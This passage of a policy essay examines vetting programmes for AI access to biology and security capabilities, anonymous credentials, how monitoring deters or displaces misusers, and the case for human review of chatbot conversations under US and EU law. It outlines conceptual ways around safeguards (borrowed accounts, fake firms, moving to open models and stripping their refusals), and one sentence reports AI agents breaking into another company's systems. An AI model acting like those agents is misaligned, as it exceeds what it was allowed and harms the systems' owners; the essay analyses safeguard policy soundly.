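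A person planning an attack alone also remains unknown when the gate refuses him, unless the company links his attempts. He becomes easier to notice if he applies for access, because he must give a name, an institution and a purpose that someone can check. A forged affiliation on an application for access to advanced virology would be much better evidence of bad intentions than a question about a virus.

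### False identities, borrowed accounts and insiders

An identity document doesn't show what someone intends to do, so a person planning an attack alone, with no criminal record, could pass an ID check under his own name. OpenAI's biology programme is harder to enter because it accepts only organisations. He would need a real organisation to vouch for him or a convincing fake one.

A patient person could set up a convincing fake firm. Anthropic accepts a small security-testing firm that has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can produce a client reference or similar document. One person could register a company and wait a year, but recruiting two certified testers would be harder, and he would no longer be acting alone.

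Borrowing or buying access from someone who has it may be simpler. Customers of the resellers in Anthropic's biology cases did this with ordinary accounts. In the Telugu version of its application form for cybersecurity access, OpenAI forbids customers to share or resell their access without written consent, but acknowledges that the programme's checks can't prevent all misuse. Anthropic adds technical obstacles by limiting the number of users in its higher tiers, requiring organisations in those tiers to control the devices, and not yet approving products that let a customer's own clients write prompts to the model.

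Leaks become more likely as a programme grows. Suppose each approved account has a 0.1% chance per year of an outsider gaining access to it, independently of the others. With 500 accounts, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 39%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. So a company that admits more people out of fairness also has to watch the accounts more closely.

Authorised insiders are a different problem, because they pass every check honestly. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters was authorised to handle anthrax, so trusted access would have placed fewer restrictions on him than on the public. OpenAI requires insider controls, which makes the employer partly responsible, and the employer can see an employee's behaviour as well as his prompts. But customers declare these controls on a form. OpenAI reserves the right to ask for further documents, though its terms don't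 provide for routine inspections.

Checking that a user's purpose fits their institution's mission would also fail to stop state-supported scientists at a military laboratory whose mission includes work on viruses. A company can exclude such a laboratory because of its country or owner, but that is a judgement about governments and provides little information about the particular scientist.

### Who is left out

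OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. The program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which leaves out someone who studies biology at home without an institution.

Students at a university are in a better position. OpenAI's biology terms allow supervised scientific education, so one application could cover a whole class. For its discounted research plan, Anthropic similarly verifies a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add the rest of the laboratory. The plan doesn't unlock Fable for biology, but it shows that students don't each need a separate check.

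Small laboratories find the governance requirements harder to meet. OpenAI gives separation of duties as an example of an insider control, but a laboratory of three people may not have enough staff to divide the duties. Customers also have to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of their access, unless they are government bodies that can't legally agree to this. A large drug company can accept that risk much more easily than a small charity can.

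Location also affects who gets access. *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reported that GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to qualified customers in the United States. Scientists elsewhere waited almost five months. A university in a poor country may also lack the registrations, security staff and certificates that make an application easy to approve. It could look less trustworthy on paper than a cosmetics company in California, even if it were studying a disease that kills many people nearby.

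AI companies have taken steps that reduce how many people are excluded and how much exclusion harms them, but the companies still choose whom to help. OpenAI pays the access costs of vetted developers who work on pandemic preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Under Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, projects that trigger its biology classifiers may be eligible for exemptions. More precise blocking would also help people who never apply, and Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives.

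Proponents can also point out that governments have long restricted who may handle dangerous pathogens, and few scientists think this is unjust. This precedent supports restricting access in principle more than it supports the current system, in which a private company decides who may have help in thinking about biology. A pathogen licence covers a physical material and is issued by a public authority under published law. Both OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw access at their "sole discretion". Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cybersecurity programme reapply after seven days, but its rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. The American government's role in the biology programme adds some public oversight, though this may not reassure scientists in countries that have poor relations with the United States.

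### Proving a qualification without giving a name

Vetting also takes away users' anonymity. If a company stores a scientist's passport details alongside her conversations, it knows who wrote them, and so would anyone who stole its records. A simple improvement would be to have an outside firm check the passport and tell the company only whether she passed.

Anonymous credentials go further. They let someone prove that she holds a qualification without revealing who she is. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed an early version, the blind signature, in the 1980s. Suppose a university wants to certify its virologists to an AI company. It publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The numbers are chosen so that raising something to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original, if all results are remainders after division by N. In simplified form:

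1. The scientist's computer picks a random account number m and a random disguise r, and sends the university m·rᵉ.
2. The university confirms that she is a qualified virologist and raises what it received to the power d. This gives mᵈ·r.
3. Her computer divides by r, which leaves mᵈ. This is the university's signature on an account number that it has never seen.
4. She gives m and mᵈ to the AI company, which raises mᵈ to the power e. If the answer is m, the signature is genuine.

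The company learns that the university has approved this account, but not whose it is. Even if the company and the university compared records, they could not match the account to a person, because r hid the number when the university signed it.

The company can still monitor account m closely, link everything it does, and ban it. If the university signs only one number per scientist, a banned scientist can't come back with a new one. However, the company could not give her name to the police, which matters a great deal if the monitor finds a real plot. More elaborate designs attach an encrypted copy of the name that a third party can decrypt, for instance under a court order, but the scientist then has to trust that third party.

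Such a credential hides her well only if many people hold one. If a university has certified six people to work on poxviruses, the company can guess who she is from a few questions she asks about her experiments. A credential from a national scientific body with thousands of members would hide her better. She could also lend her credential to someone else, unless it were tied to a device that she had to keep. Scientists without an institution would still be excluded, since nobody would certify them.

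Applicants to OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity programmes and Anthropic's cybersecurity programme must identify themselves, and none of the application pages lists an anonymous credential as an alternative. SecureDNA's exemptions show that institutions can issue digital proof that a scientist may work with a particular pathogen. But the exemptions are designed to alert named people whenever someone uses one. These alerts protect against insiders, but they remove the anonymity that a blind signature would preserve.

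## Whether monitoring deters misusers or moves them elsewhere

Someone an AI company refuses to vet can give up, find a model that nobody monitors, or try an ordinary account and hope to go unnoticed. People who merely suspect that a company is watching have the same choices before they type anything. A monitor that never catches anyone may therefore prevent an attack, or it may just send the attacker elsewhere.

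### A simple model of the choice

Deterrence theory assumes that people compare their options. Let V be the value a would-be misuser places on the monitored model's help and p his own estimate of the chance of getting caught. Let L be what he would lose if that happened, which might be his account, his freedom or the attack itself. Asking the monitored model is then worth

(1 − p)·V − p·L

to him. Let W be the value of the next best source, after subtracting the trouble of using it. Giving up is worth zero. If W is zero or more, he stays with the monitored model as long as p is below

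p* = (V − W) / (V + L).

Suppose V is 100 and L is 300. If a misuser has no other source of help (W = 0), he will accept a risk of up to 25%. If an unmonitored model offers help worth 80 (W = 80), he will leave once the risk passes 5%. A good alternative therefore makes it easier to drive misusers off a service. But a misuser who leaves will give up only if the alternative isn't worth the trouble, and the company's monitoring doesn't affect that.

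If 100 would-be misusers use a leading model without monitoring, and each has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack, we should expect ten attacks. (The rate is unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) If the company then starts monitoring and stops half of those who keep using its model, their chance falls to 5%. In this example, those who move to an unmonitored model have an 8% chance if it is nearly as good, or 2% if it is much worse.

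| Give up | Move | Persist | Expected attacks if the unmonitored model is good | Expected attacks if it is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

When the unmonitored model is good, the number of attacks depends mainly on the share of people who move to it. If 60 people move, stopping 90% of those who persist instead of half would prevent less than one further attack. Better detection helps much more when the unmonitored model is poor, because the share who persist then matters most.

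### What research on crime shows

In *Deterrence*, which restates his influential 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin explains that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law cut arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes, but only by threatening them with 25 years or more in prison. Visible policing worked better. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime locations reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

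Tyler (2025) also ranks certainty first in *Perceptual Deterrence*, but cautions that people's estimates of risk don't always affect how much they break rules, though they often do.

The studies Nagin describes concern unpaid fines, street crime and similar offences, so it is uncertain how far they apply to someone with an ideological cause. An attacker who expects to die won't care about a prison sentence, but long sentences add little deterrence for ordinary criminals either. He may care a great deal about failing, so the likelihood of being caught before he can attack could still influence him.

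If the model is right, such a person would be hard to deter but would readily switch to another AI system. If he values the help at 1,000 instead of 100 and has no alternative, he will accept up to a 77% risk of getting caught. If an unmonitored AI system offers help worth 900, he will switch to it once the risk reaches about 8%. Fear of getting caught can also make an attacker hurry. Aum Shinrikyo rushed its attack on the Tokyo subway because it expected a police raid.

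Nagin reports that studies of extra police patrols found no material shift of crime to the surrounding streets, and in some cases crime fell there too. This is weak evidence about AI misuse, because someone who wants a different model can easily download one.

### What innocent people did after 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency. Many people learned at once that the American government might be watching what they did online, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

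In *Chilling Effects*, Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell roughly 19% after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. A regression that accounted for the existing trend estimated an immediate drop of more than 30% of May 2013's total.

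There was no true control group, since the news reached everyone. Penney used other articles for comparison. Views of one presumably safer group, articles about American security forces, fell much less, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62, below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

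An earlier study, Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), tracked Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. In one version of the paper, searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Reuters gives 5% for earlier research of this kind. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statisticians' blog StatsChat, described the change as small but definite, and called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration". Penney adds that some people may have made the same searches on another search engine, in which case part of the apparent deterrence was displacement.

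Not everyone who expects surveillance changes what they do. Penney cites Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor, in which the response "faded quickly". Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* mentions a survey of Muslim Americans in which few reported changing their online behaviour, although they believed the government was watching.

There is fairly good evidence that some innocent people avoid sensitive subjects when they feel watched. In the model, a tiny risk can be enough to deter them, because a mildly curious reader (with a V of 1 instead of 100) gives up once the risk passes about 0.3%. Monitoring therefore deters curious people first and committed attackers last, which is the reverse of what a company wants. The company does gain a little, because fewer curious questions mean fewer false alarms. If a fifth fewer innocent people were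 flagged, the share of correct flags in the earlier example would rise from one in 12,000 to about one in 9,700.

Chatbot users may react differently from Wikipedia readers. They have accounts that a company can trace, but they also get more in return for taking a risk. An AI company could repeat Penney's design on its own records by comparing the number of questions about weapons before and after a widely reported arrest. This would require only aggregate totals, but those totals would not show whether people had given up or moved to another model.

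### How good the alternative is

Open-weight models are the most obvious alternative, and several organisations have measured how far they trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found longer lags. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open model at its release in June, similar overall to a GPT model from the previous December.

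In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skills, leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, based on a figure from October 2026.

Open models may be further behind than these estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also looks wider on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, in which the open model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi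 K3 never did.

None of this measures skill at making biological weapons, and AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities. CAISI tested how models respond to sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered far more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though the test didn't check whether the answers were correct. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 privately can remove its remaining refusals.

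For a particular capability, the lag is roughly how long monitoring can keep it from someone willing to switch to an open model. A patient planner can wait that long, but AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Half a year may be long enough to update DNA-screening software, but it is probably too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine. Defenders gain no time if open models can already do what the planner needs. SecureBio, which tests AI models on biology, reports that the leading models have passed its human-expert baselines, so open models a few months behind may be close to those baselines or past them.

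Moving takes some effort, though. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few individuals own, so someone planning alone would have to rent such hardware or settle for a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading ones within a year. Someone using their own computer could therefore be further behind the leading models than the headline lags suggest.

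Some people also return to a service that has banned them, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did when she opened a second ChatGPT account. The operator of the scientists' platform returned to Claude but rerouted sensitive questions to other models. An impulsive person probably won't set up a private model, but someone with months to plan might.

Governments could make the alternative less useful, for example by restricting the release of dangerous open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models doesn't cover open ones so far. Supporters of openness reply that defenders need these models too. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

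### Publicity and secrecy

A monitor can deter people only if they know about it, but it catches more of them if they don't. In the example of 100 misusers, all of them would stay on the service if the monitoring were secret. The company would stop half, and we should expect five attacks from the rest. If the unmonitored model is good, announcing the monitor leads to fewer attacks than keeping it secret only when at least six people give up for every ten who move. This is because someone who moves to a good unmonitored model is more likely to carry out an attack than someone who stays where the company might stop them. If the unmonitored model is poor, announcing the monitor always leads to fewer attacks. Both results assume that misusers who stay on the service don't become more careful once they know about the monitor.

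Nagin makes a related distinction between police as "apprehension agents", who catch people after a crime, and as "sentinels", who prevent crimes by being visible. He thinks most deterrence comes from the sentinel role. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. Misusing a chatbot resembles fraud in that it happens in private, where no patrol passes by. The user has to learn about the monitor from a policy, a news report or the message he sees when it blocks him.

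AI companies can publicise that they monitor use while keeping the details secret. Most already do something like this by publishing their policies but not their classifiers. Reports of arrests, such as that of the Florida woman who used Claude as a diary, make the risk of being caught more vivid. But they may also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, and the referral in Palm Beach was possible only because a man wrote openly about his plan.

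Publicity about monitoring can lose its deterrent effect on people who misuse a model and go unpunished. According to passages from Nagin's 2013 review quoted in Exploring the Problem Space (2022), novices think the risk of punishment is higher than experienced offenders do, and people lower their estimates when they get away with something. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the company reports a fifth of dangerous requests to the police, and a 50% chance that it reports none. At first he puts the risk of being reported at 10% per request. If he makes ten such requests and the police never come, his estimate falls to about 2%. If a classifier only blocks his requests, he therefore learns that trying again carries little risk.

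### Whether it matters who reads

Misusers care much more about what happens after they write something than about whether software or an employee reads it. Neither aggregate analysis nor a fully encrypted service that alerts nobody is likely to deter someone who acts alone and understands how the system works.

Software that reads and links requests could deter misuse better than human reviewers in one respect, because it examines everyone, and a well-informed planner would know that reviewers can't. It works more like a guard on watch, whereas reviewers investigate afterward.

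Human review has an advantage over privacy-preserving monitoring because it can lead to more serious consequences. Nagin stresses that apprehension deters only if the consequences are unpleasant enough, though they need not be draconian. A ban is a small loss to someone who can open another account. If the loss L is 10 instead of 300, the planner with no alternative will accept up to a 91% risk of detection instead of 25%. A visit from the police is much worse, but few people would let software decide when to involve them. Privacy-preserving monitoring can therefore deter as well as human review only if it leads to something more serious than a ban. An alert to the planner's employer might be enough, but a personal subscription isn't tied to an employer.

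A company that advertises that nobody reads its users' conversations reassures misusers too. It could say instead that software checks every conversation, and that staff read one only if the software finds signs of a serious plot. That should worry misusers more than other people. But in Penney's study, many readers avoided encyclopedia articles that were legal to read, so careful wording may not reassure law-abiding users.

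## Whether catastrophic stakes justify reading individual conversations

Even if human review discourages some law-abiding users, it might be worth having if it prevented an attack that would kill millions of people. This argument predates chatbots, and two of its best-known versions come from Richard Posner, an American judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford.

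### How Posner and Bostrom argue

Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) applies cost-benefit analysis to four extreme risks, including bioterrorism. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, sets out the calculation for bioterrorism. Posner supposes that the worst attack would kill 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the loss is $700 trillion, which he raises to $1 quadrillion to allow for other damage. The country was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention. That spending would be justified if the yearly chance of such an attack were about two in a million, which is the spending divided by the loss. Posner thought the real chance was much higher and concluded that the country should do more.

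Parson finds this conclusion persuasive but points out that it leaves open what to do. When Posner turns to the main options, stronger police powers and limits on civil and scientific liberties, he drops his framework without comment and relies on his intuition that civil libertarians exaggerate the harm. A review in the New York Review of Books made a similar complaint about a later book, in which the harm from a catastrophic attack almost always outweighed individual rights. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, adds that Posner falls back on "better safe than sorry" when he doesn't know a probability, although he had confidently used invented probabilities to analyse preventive war.

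Parson's review contains a better argument for Posner's side. A successful attack would surely lead to restrictions far more severe than any now proposed, so people who care about liberty also have a reason to prevent an attack.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the more extreme possibility that some future technology could make mass destruction so easy that a few malicious people would almost certainly devastate civilisation. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to do this and could not be deterred. The only general protection would be policing good enough to stop nearly all of them in advance.

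Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what that might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches and decides whether to ask the wearer for an explanation or send someone to investigate. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would strongly support even jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter.

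Bostrom says the risk is a considerable reason in favour of such surveillance, but that there are also weighty reasons against it, and he offers no overall verdict. Critics sometimes miss this. In an online discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that attacks the proposal, a commenter objected that Bostrom had never presented it as a complete answer, and the essay's author admitted to being a little sloppy.

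Bostrom's argument gives limited support to human review of chatbot conversations. It calls for surveillance that stops attackers extremely reliably, which no AI company can provide while people can run open-weight models privately. He also defines devastation as an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than a billion people. For partial protection against biological weapons, he suggests vetting laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA.

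### What human review would have to add

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is 0.1%. The expected toll is then 10,000 deaths a year. A monitoring system that cut the risk by a tenth would save an expected 1,000 lives a year, which could justify a good deal of intrusion.

But the benefit attributed to human review in this calculation includes what automated reading achieves by itself. The case for human review depends on how much further it reduces the risk. If it removes only another 1% of the original risk, it saves an expected 100 lives a year.

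| Share of the original risk that human review removes | Lives saved a year if the yearly chance of attack is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A hundredth | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| A thousandth | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Parson makes the same criticism of Posner's method, which compares total spending with total loss and ignores what further spending would achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, it makes sense to spend nothing on reducing it, however terrible the risk is.

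The yearly chance of an attack is very uncertain. Parson guessed that for catastrophic bioterrorism it was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and said that nobody had a well-founded estimate. The effect of human review is even more uncertain because it depends on several other unknown numbers. Suppose half the risk comes from people who use a monitored model. Software flags a fifth of them but can't tell whether they are dangerous. Reviewers recognise the danger in a quarter of those cases, and the company or the police then prevent the attack 40% of the time. Together, these figures mean that human review reduces the total risk by 1%, saving 100 lives a year. It would save only about six lives a year if all four figures were double their true values, and 1,600 if they were half.

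The contribution could also be negative, if fear of human readers drove planners to unmonitored models or made troubled people less candid.

The benefit looks smaller when divided among all the users who lose privacy. At Posner's $7 million a life, saving 100 lives a year is worth $700 million, or about 58 cents for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. If the average user would pay a dollar a year to be sure that no employee would ever read their conversations, the loss of privacy would outweigh the benefit. If human review saved 1,000 lives a year, the benefit would be nearly six dollars per user, and review would probably be justified. Parson doubts that anyone can put a price on lost liberty, but a person who rejects such prices still has to decide whether saving 100 lives a year justifies human review.

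### Small chances of enormous harm

A calculation like this can justify almost any measure if the imagined disaster is bad enough. If putting a camera in every bedroom had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the death of all eight billion people, it would save 8,000 expected lives. By that standard, the cameras would be better than monitoring that cut the risk in the example by a tenth.

Refusing to act on small probabilities would also be a mistake. In Posner's example, a two-kilometre-wide asteroid has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking in a given year and would kill 1.5 billion people. The expected toll is 6,000 deaths a year, and Parson agrees that governments should spend more on tracking asteroids. Though small, the probability is based on the record of past impacts and a count of the objects in nearby orbits.

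Parson is much less impressed by Posner's analysis of a particle accelerator that had a remote chance of destroying the Earth, because reasonable changes to its guesses could reverse the conclusion. The case for human review of chatbot conversations has the same weakness. A 0.1% yearly chance of an attack is not tiny, but the result changes completely with the guesses about what reviewers would add.

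Monitoring might also contribute to a disaster. Bostrom warns that better surveillance could help despotic governments protect themselves from rebellion. If a monitoring system raised the yearly chance of political violence that killed 10 million people by 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be 100 lives a year, enough to cancel the benefit in the example. This added risk is as speculative as the other numbers, but leaving it out of the calculation treats it as zero.

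Critics also dispute the original probabilities. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The number of such people affects the calculation. A libertarian review, *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours* (2006), accuses Posner of trying to frighten readers into accepting an ever more powerful state, but his motives have no bearing on the calculation.

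### Lesser offences, theft and dissidents

Posner returned to the subject in a 2005 newspaper article, arguing that the government should be able to collect data about innocent Americans, but only to protect national security. The law professor Daniel Solove asked on his blog, TeachPrivacy, how anyone could enforce that limit. Some people had argued that even drug trafficking was a matter of national security, and officials had used the term to cover up many abuses.

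Bostrom's example shows how strong the temptation would be to use a monitoring system against ordinary crime. He estimates that if his system cost about $140 per person a year, it would plausibly pay for itself by reducing such crime. Those savings would depend on the police using the system for that purpose.

AI companies already act on many kinds of misuse besides mass-casualty weapons when their monitoring finds them, such as threats of shootings and evasion of regional restrictions. The companies never promised to look only for such weapons, but this practice means that a user can't assume a reviewer looking for a biological weapon will ignore everything else.

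One remedy is to limit by law what the police can do with the results. De Mello Barreto suggests letting them use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if it reveals other crimes. Under that rule, the police could not have acted on the messages of the man in Palm Beach who described a plan to murder his former girlfriend. Most people would want an exception for cases like that. A legislature could allow one for threats to life and still exclude drug, immigration and tax cases, but it would have to keep refusing requests to widen the exception.

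The risk of theft is mainly a reason not to store conversations, because a thief can steal a stored conversation whether or not an employee reads it. Software that links conversations may also need to store them. Human review adds to the risk because some employees must be able to open readable text, and someone could bribe or deceive those employees.

A government could also use a chatbot monitor against dissidents, as critics feared would happen with Apple's plan to scan photos. Human reviewers might refuse such an order or tell a journalist, although in an authoritarian country that would take great courage. Fully automated software would apply the order to every user, so a system that requires people to approve each case may be safer in this respect. De Mello Barreto also worries about democracies, where companies without clear legal limits may hand over more than they have to.

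### Whether software can invade privacy

Defenders of privacy-preserving monitoring could use an argument from Posner's 2005 article. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy" because a computer is not a sentient being. He argued that letting computers search the data first would keep intelligence officers from reading most private information. On this view, automated reading harms innocent people very little, and nearly all of the intrusion that needs justifying comes from human review.

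Solove replied that by this reasoning a government could put cameras in everyone's home, as long as only computers watched. People would still fear what the government might do with the recordings, and might speak less freely. He also found the argument hard to reconcile with a judgment in which Posner himself said that disclosing medical records could invade patients' privacy even if nobody could identify them.

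Posner's *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008) distinguishes the wish to keep something private for its own sake from the fear that somebody will use it to cause harm. A woman may be distressed that a stranger in a distant country saw nude photographs of her, even if he destroyed them and nothing else happened. She has a different and stronger grievance if he uses them to blackmail her.

Software that only blocks dangerous answers causes users little fear of consequences and little distress about being read. If it can also close an account or alert an employer, users have reason to fear the consequences, even though no stranger has seen their words. Human review adds the distress of being read. Reviewers would read only a small number of users' conversations, but nobody knows in advance whose they will be.

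That uncertainty affects how people think as well as what they say. Someone might use a chatbot to work out whether to leave a marriage, or to test an argument for a view they find repugnant. Bostrom expects that people who believed everything was on the record would become "more guarded and blandly conventional". The studies of Wikipedia and Google searches suggest that some people hold back when they think a government is watching. A defender of human review might say that patients still confide in therapists, who in many places must report serious threats. But a patient has usually met the therapist and chosen to talk, while a chatbot user would never know who the reviewer was.

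### American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict private companies, so an AI company that decides for itself to read users' conversations doesn't violate it. De Mello Barreto explains that a court can treat a private search as the government's if officials sufficiently encouraged it or took part in it. A federal privacy statute does restrict companies' access to communications, with exceptions for users' consent and for emergencies. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies as evidence of consent, though critics question whether that is enough.

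The law on child sexual abuse material avoids turning companies into agents of the state by requiring them to report the material they find to the national clearing house, but not to look for it. Appeals courts have upheld this arrangement. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

A law that required AI companies to report weapons plots they discovered would therefore be much safer constitutionally than one that required employees to read flagged conversations. California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers report AI safety incidents within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. But a company can avoid a duty to report by not looking for plots, or by designing its service so that it can't see users' conversations.

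A law could also require companies to keep records. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of transactions and report large ones. De Mello Barreto notes that the law covered specific kinds of transaction and gave the government no direct access without legal process. He suspects that courts would demand stronger safeguards for AI conversations.

Since his analysis appeared in March 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court has strengthened the case for protecting data that companies hold. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones that had been near the bank. Google first gave them anonymous locations and named three users only after officers narrowed the list. The Court nevertheless held that acquiring the suspect's location data was a search. It left a lower court to decide whether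 the warrant had made the search reasonable.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, derive a two-part test from the decision. Courts should ask how sensitive the data are, and whether the user shared the data wanting the company to see or use them. Chatbot conversations are clearly sensitive. The second part is harder to apply because users want the company's software to process their questions but rarely want an employee to read them.

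National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) predicts that privacy policies and consent forms will matter more in future constitutional disputes. If so, a company that tells users its staff may read their conversations might weaken users' constitutional protection against the government. This is speculative, since the Court was considering location data in *Chatrie*.

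*Chatrie* limits what the police may demand, but it doesn't stop a company from reading a conversation and volunteering it. If no employee has read the conversation, the police may still need a warrant to open it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that officers needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have given police more leeway. An employee's review can therefore make it easier for police to read the text without a warrant, which helps investigators but removes a protection for the user.

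Some legal scholars would give narrow automated searches special treatment, by analogy with police dogs. A dog sniffing luggage at an airport reveals only whether the luggage contains something illegal, so American courts don't count the sniff as a search. The analogy suits a program that looks for copies of known abuse images but is weaker for a monitor that looks for weapons plots, because most of what the monitor flags is lawful writing about biology.

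### European law

The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life and correspondence only if the law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as national security. To decide whether an interference is necessary and proportionate, European courts consider whether it can achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm.

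Human review can't be necessary if it doesn't work. Its defenders can fairly object to judging it by the number of plots foiled, because catastrophic attacks are so rare that even an excellent system might not foil one for years. But a company could still run a trial with planted testers. It would have to show that reviewers catch people whom software alone would miss, since automated reading is less intrusive.

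In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a French law that let the authorities have software analyse everyone's traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. The court treated the analysis itself as a serious interference with privacy because it covered people with no known connection to terrorism, though Posner might have seen no invasion of privacy in it. The court allowed such analysis only while the country faced a serious and genuine threat to national security that was present or foreseeable, and only if a court or independent body could review the decision and give a binding ruling.

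The judgment also required a person to re-examine any positive result before the authorities acted against someone. This review is meant to protect suspects, as is human review under the EU's rules on scanning messages. A ban on human reading would therefore not fit well with European law if a flag could lead to an arrest.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian law that required messaging services to store the content of users' messages and help the security services decrypt it. The security services had ordered Telegram to help them read the encrypted messages of six terrorism suspects, and Telegram replied that it could not do so without weakening the protection of all its users. The court ruled that requiring such decryption was disproportionate. It also objected to storing everyone's messages and to giving the security services direct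 access without adequate safeguards.

Both rulings concern what a state may require, so they don't directly decide what an AI company may choose to do. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company in the EU that relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of users' consent must show that the processing is necessary and that users' interests don't override its own. *Podchasov* would be more relevant if a government ordered a fully encrypted AI service to let people read suspicious chats. A design that could reveal only those chats would be easier to defend than one that weakened everyone's encryption.

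### Human review under conditions

Many people in this debate accept some human reading but want to restrict it. The most common proposal is to have software check everyone and let people read only what it flags. Bostrom's imagined system works this way, as did Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. De Mello Barreto would limit the software to specified signs of catastrophic misuse and prohibit companies from sending unflagged conversations to the government.

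These proposals don't specify how suspicious a conversation must look before someone reads it, but the calculation above can help set a threshold. If the 100 weapon-seekers assumed earlier contribute equally to the 0.1% yearly risk, each accounts for 100 expected deaths. Suppose reading a real weapon-seeker's conversations gives a 10% chance of stopping him, which saves ten expected lives, worth $70 million at Posner's rate. If reading an innocent user's conversations does $1,000 of harm, reading is justified once the chance that the user is a real weapon-seeker exceeds 1 in 70,000.

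The single-stage monitor described earlier, with one correct flag in 12,000, would easily pass this test. But if reviewers stopped only one in 1,000 of the weapon-seekers whose conversations they read, the threshold would rise to 1 in 700, and the monitor would fail by a wide margin. A company that wants to justify a low threshold therefore needs evidence of how often its reviewers can stop weapon-seekers.

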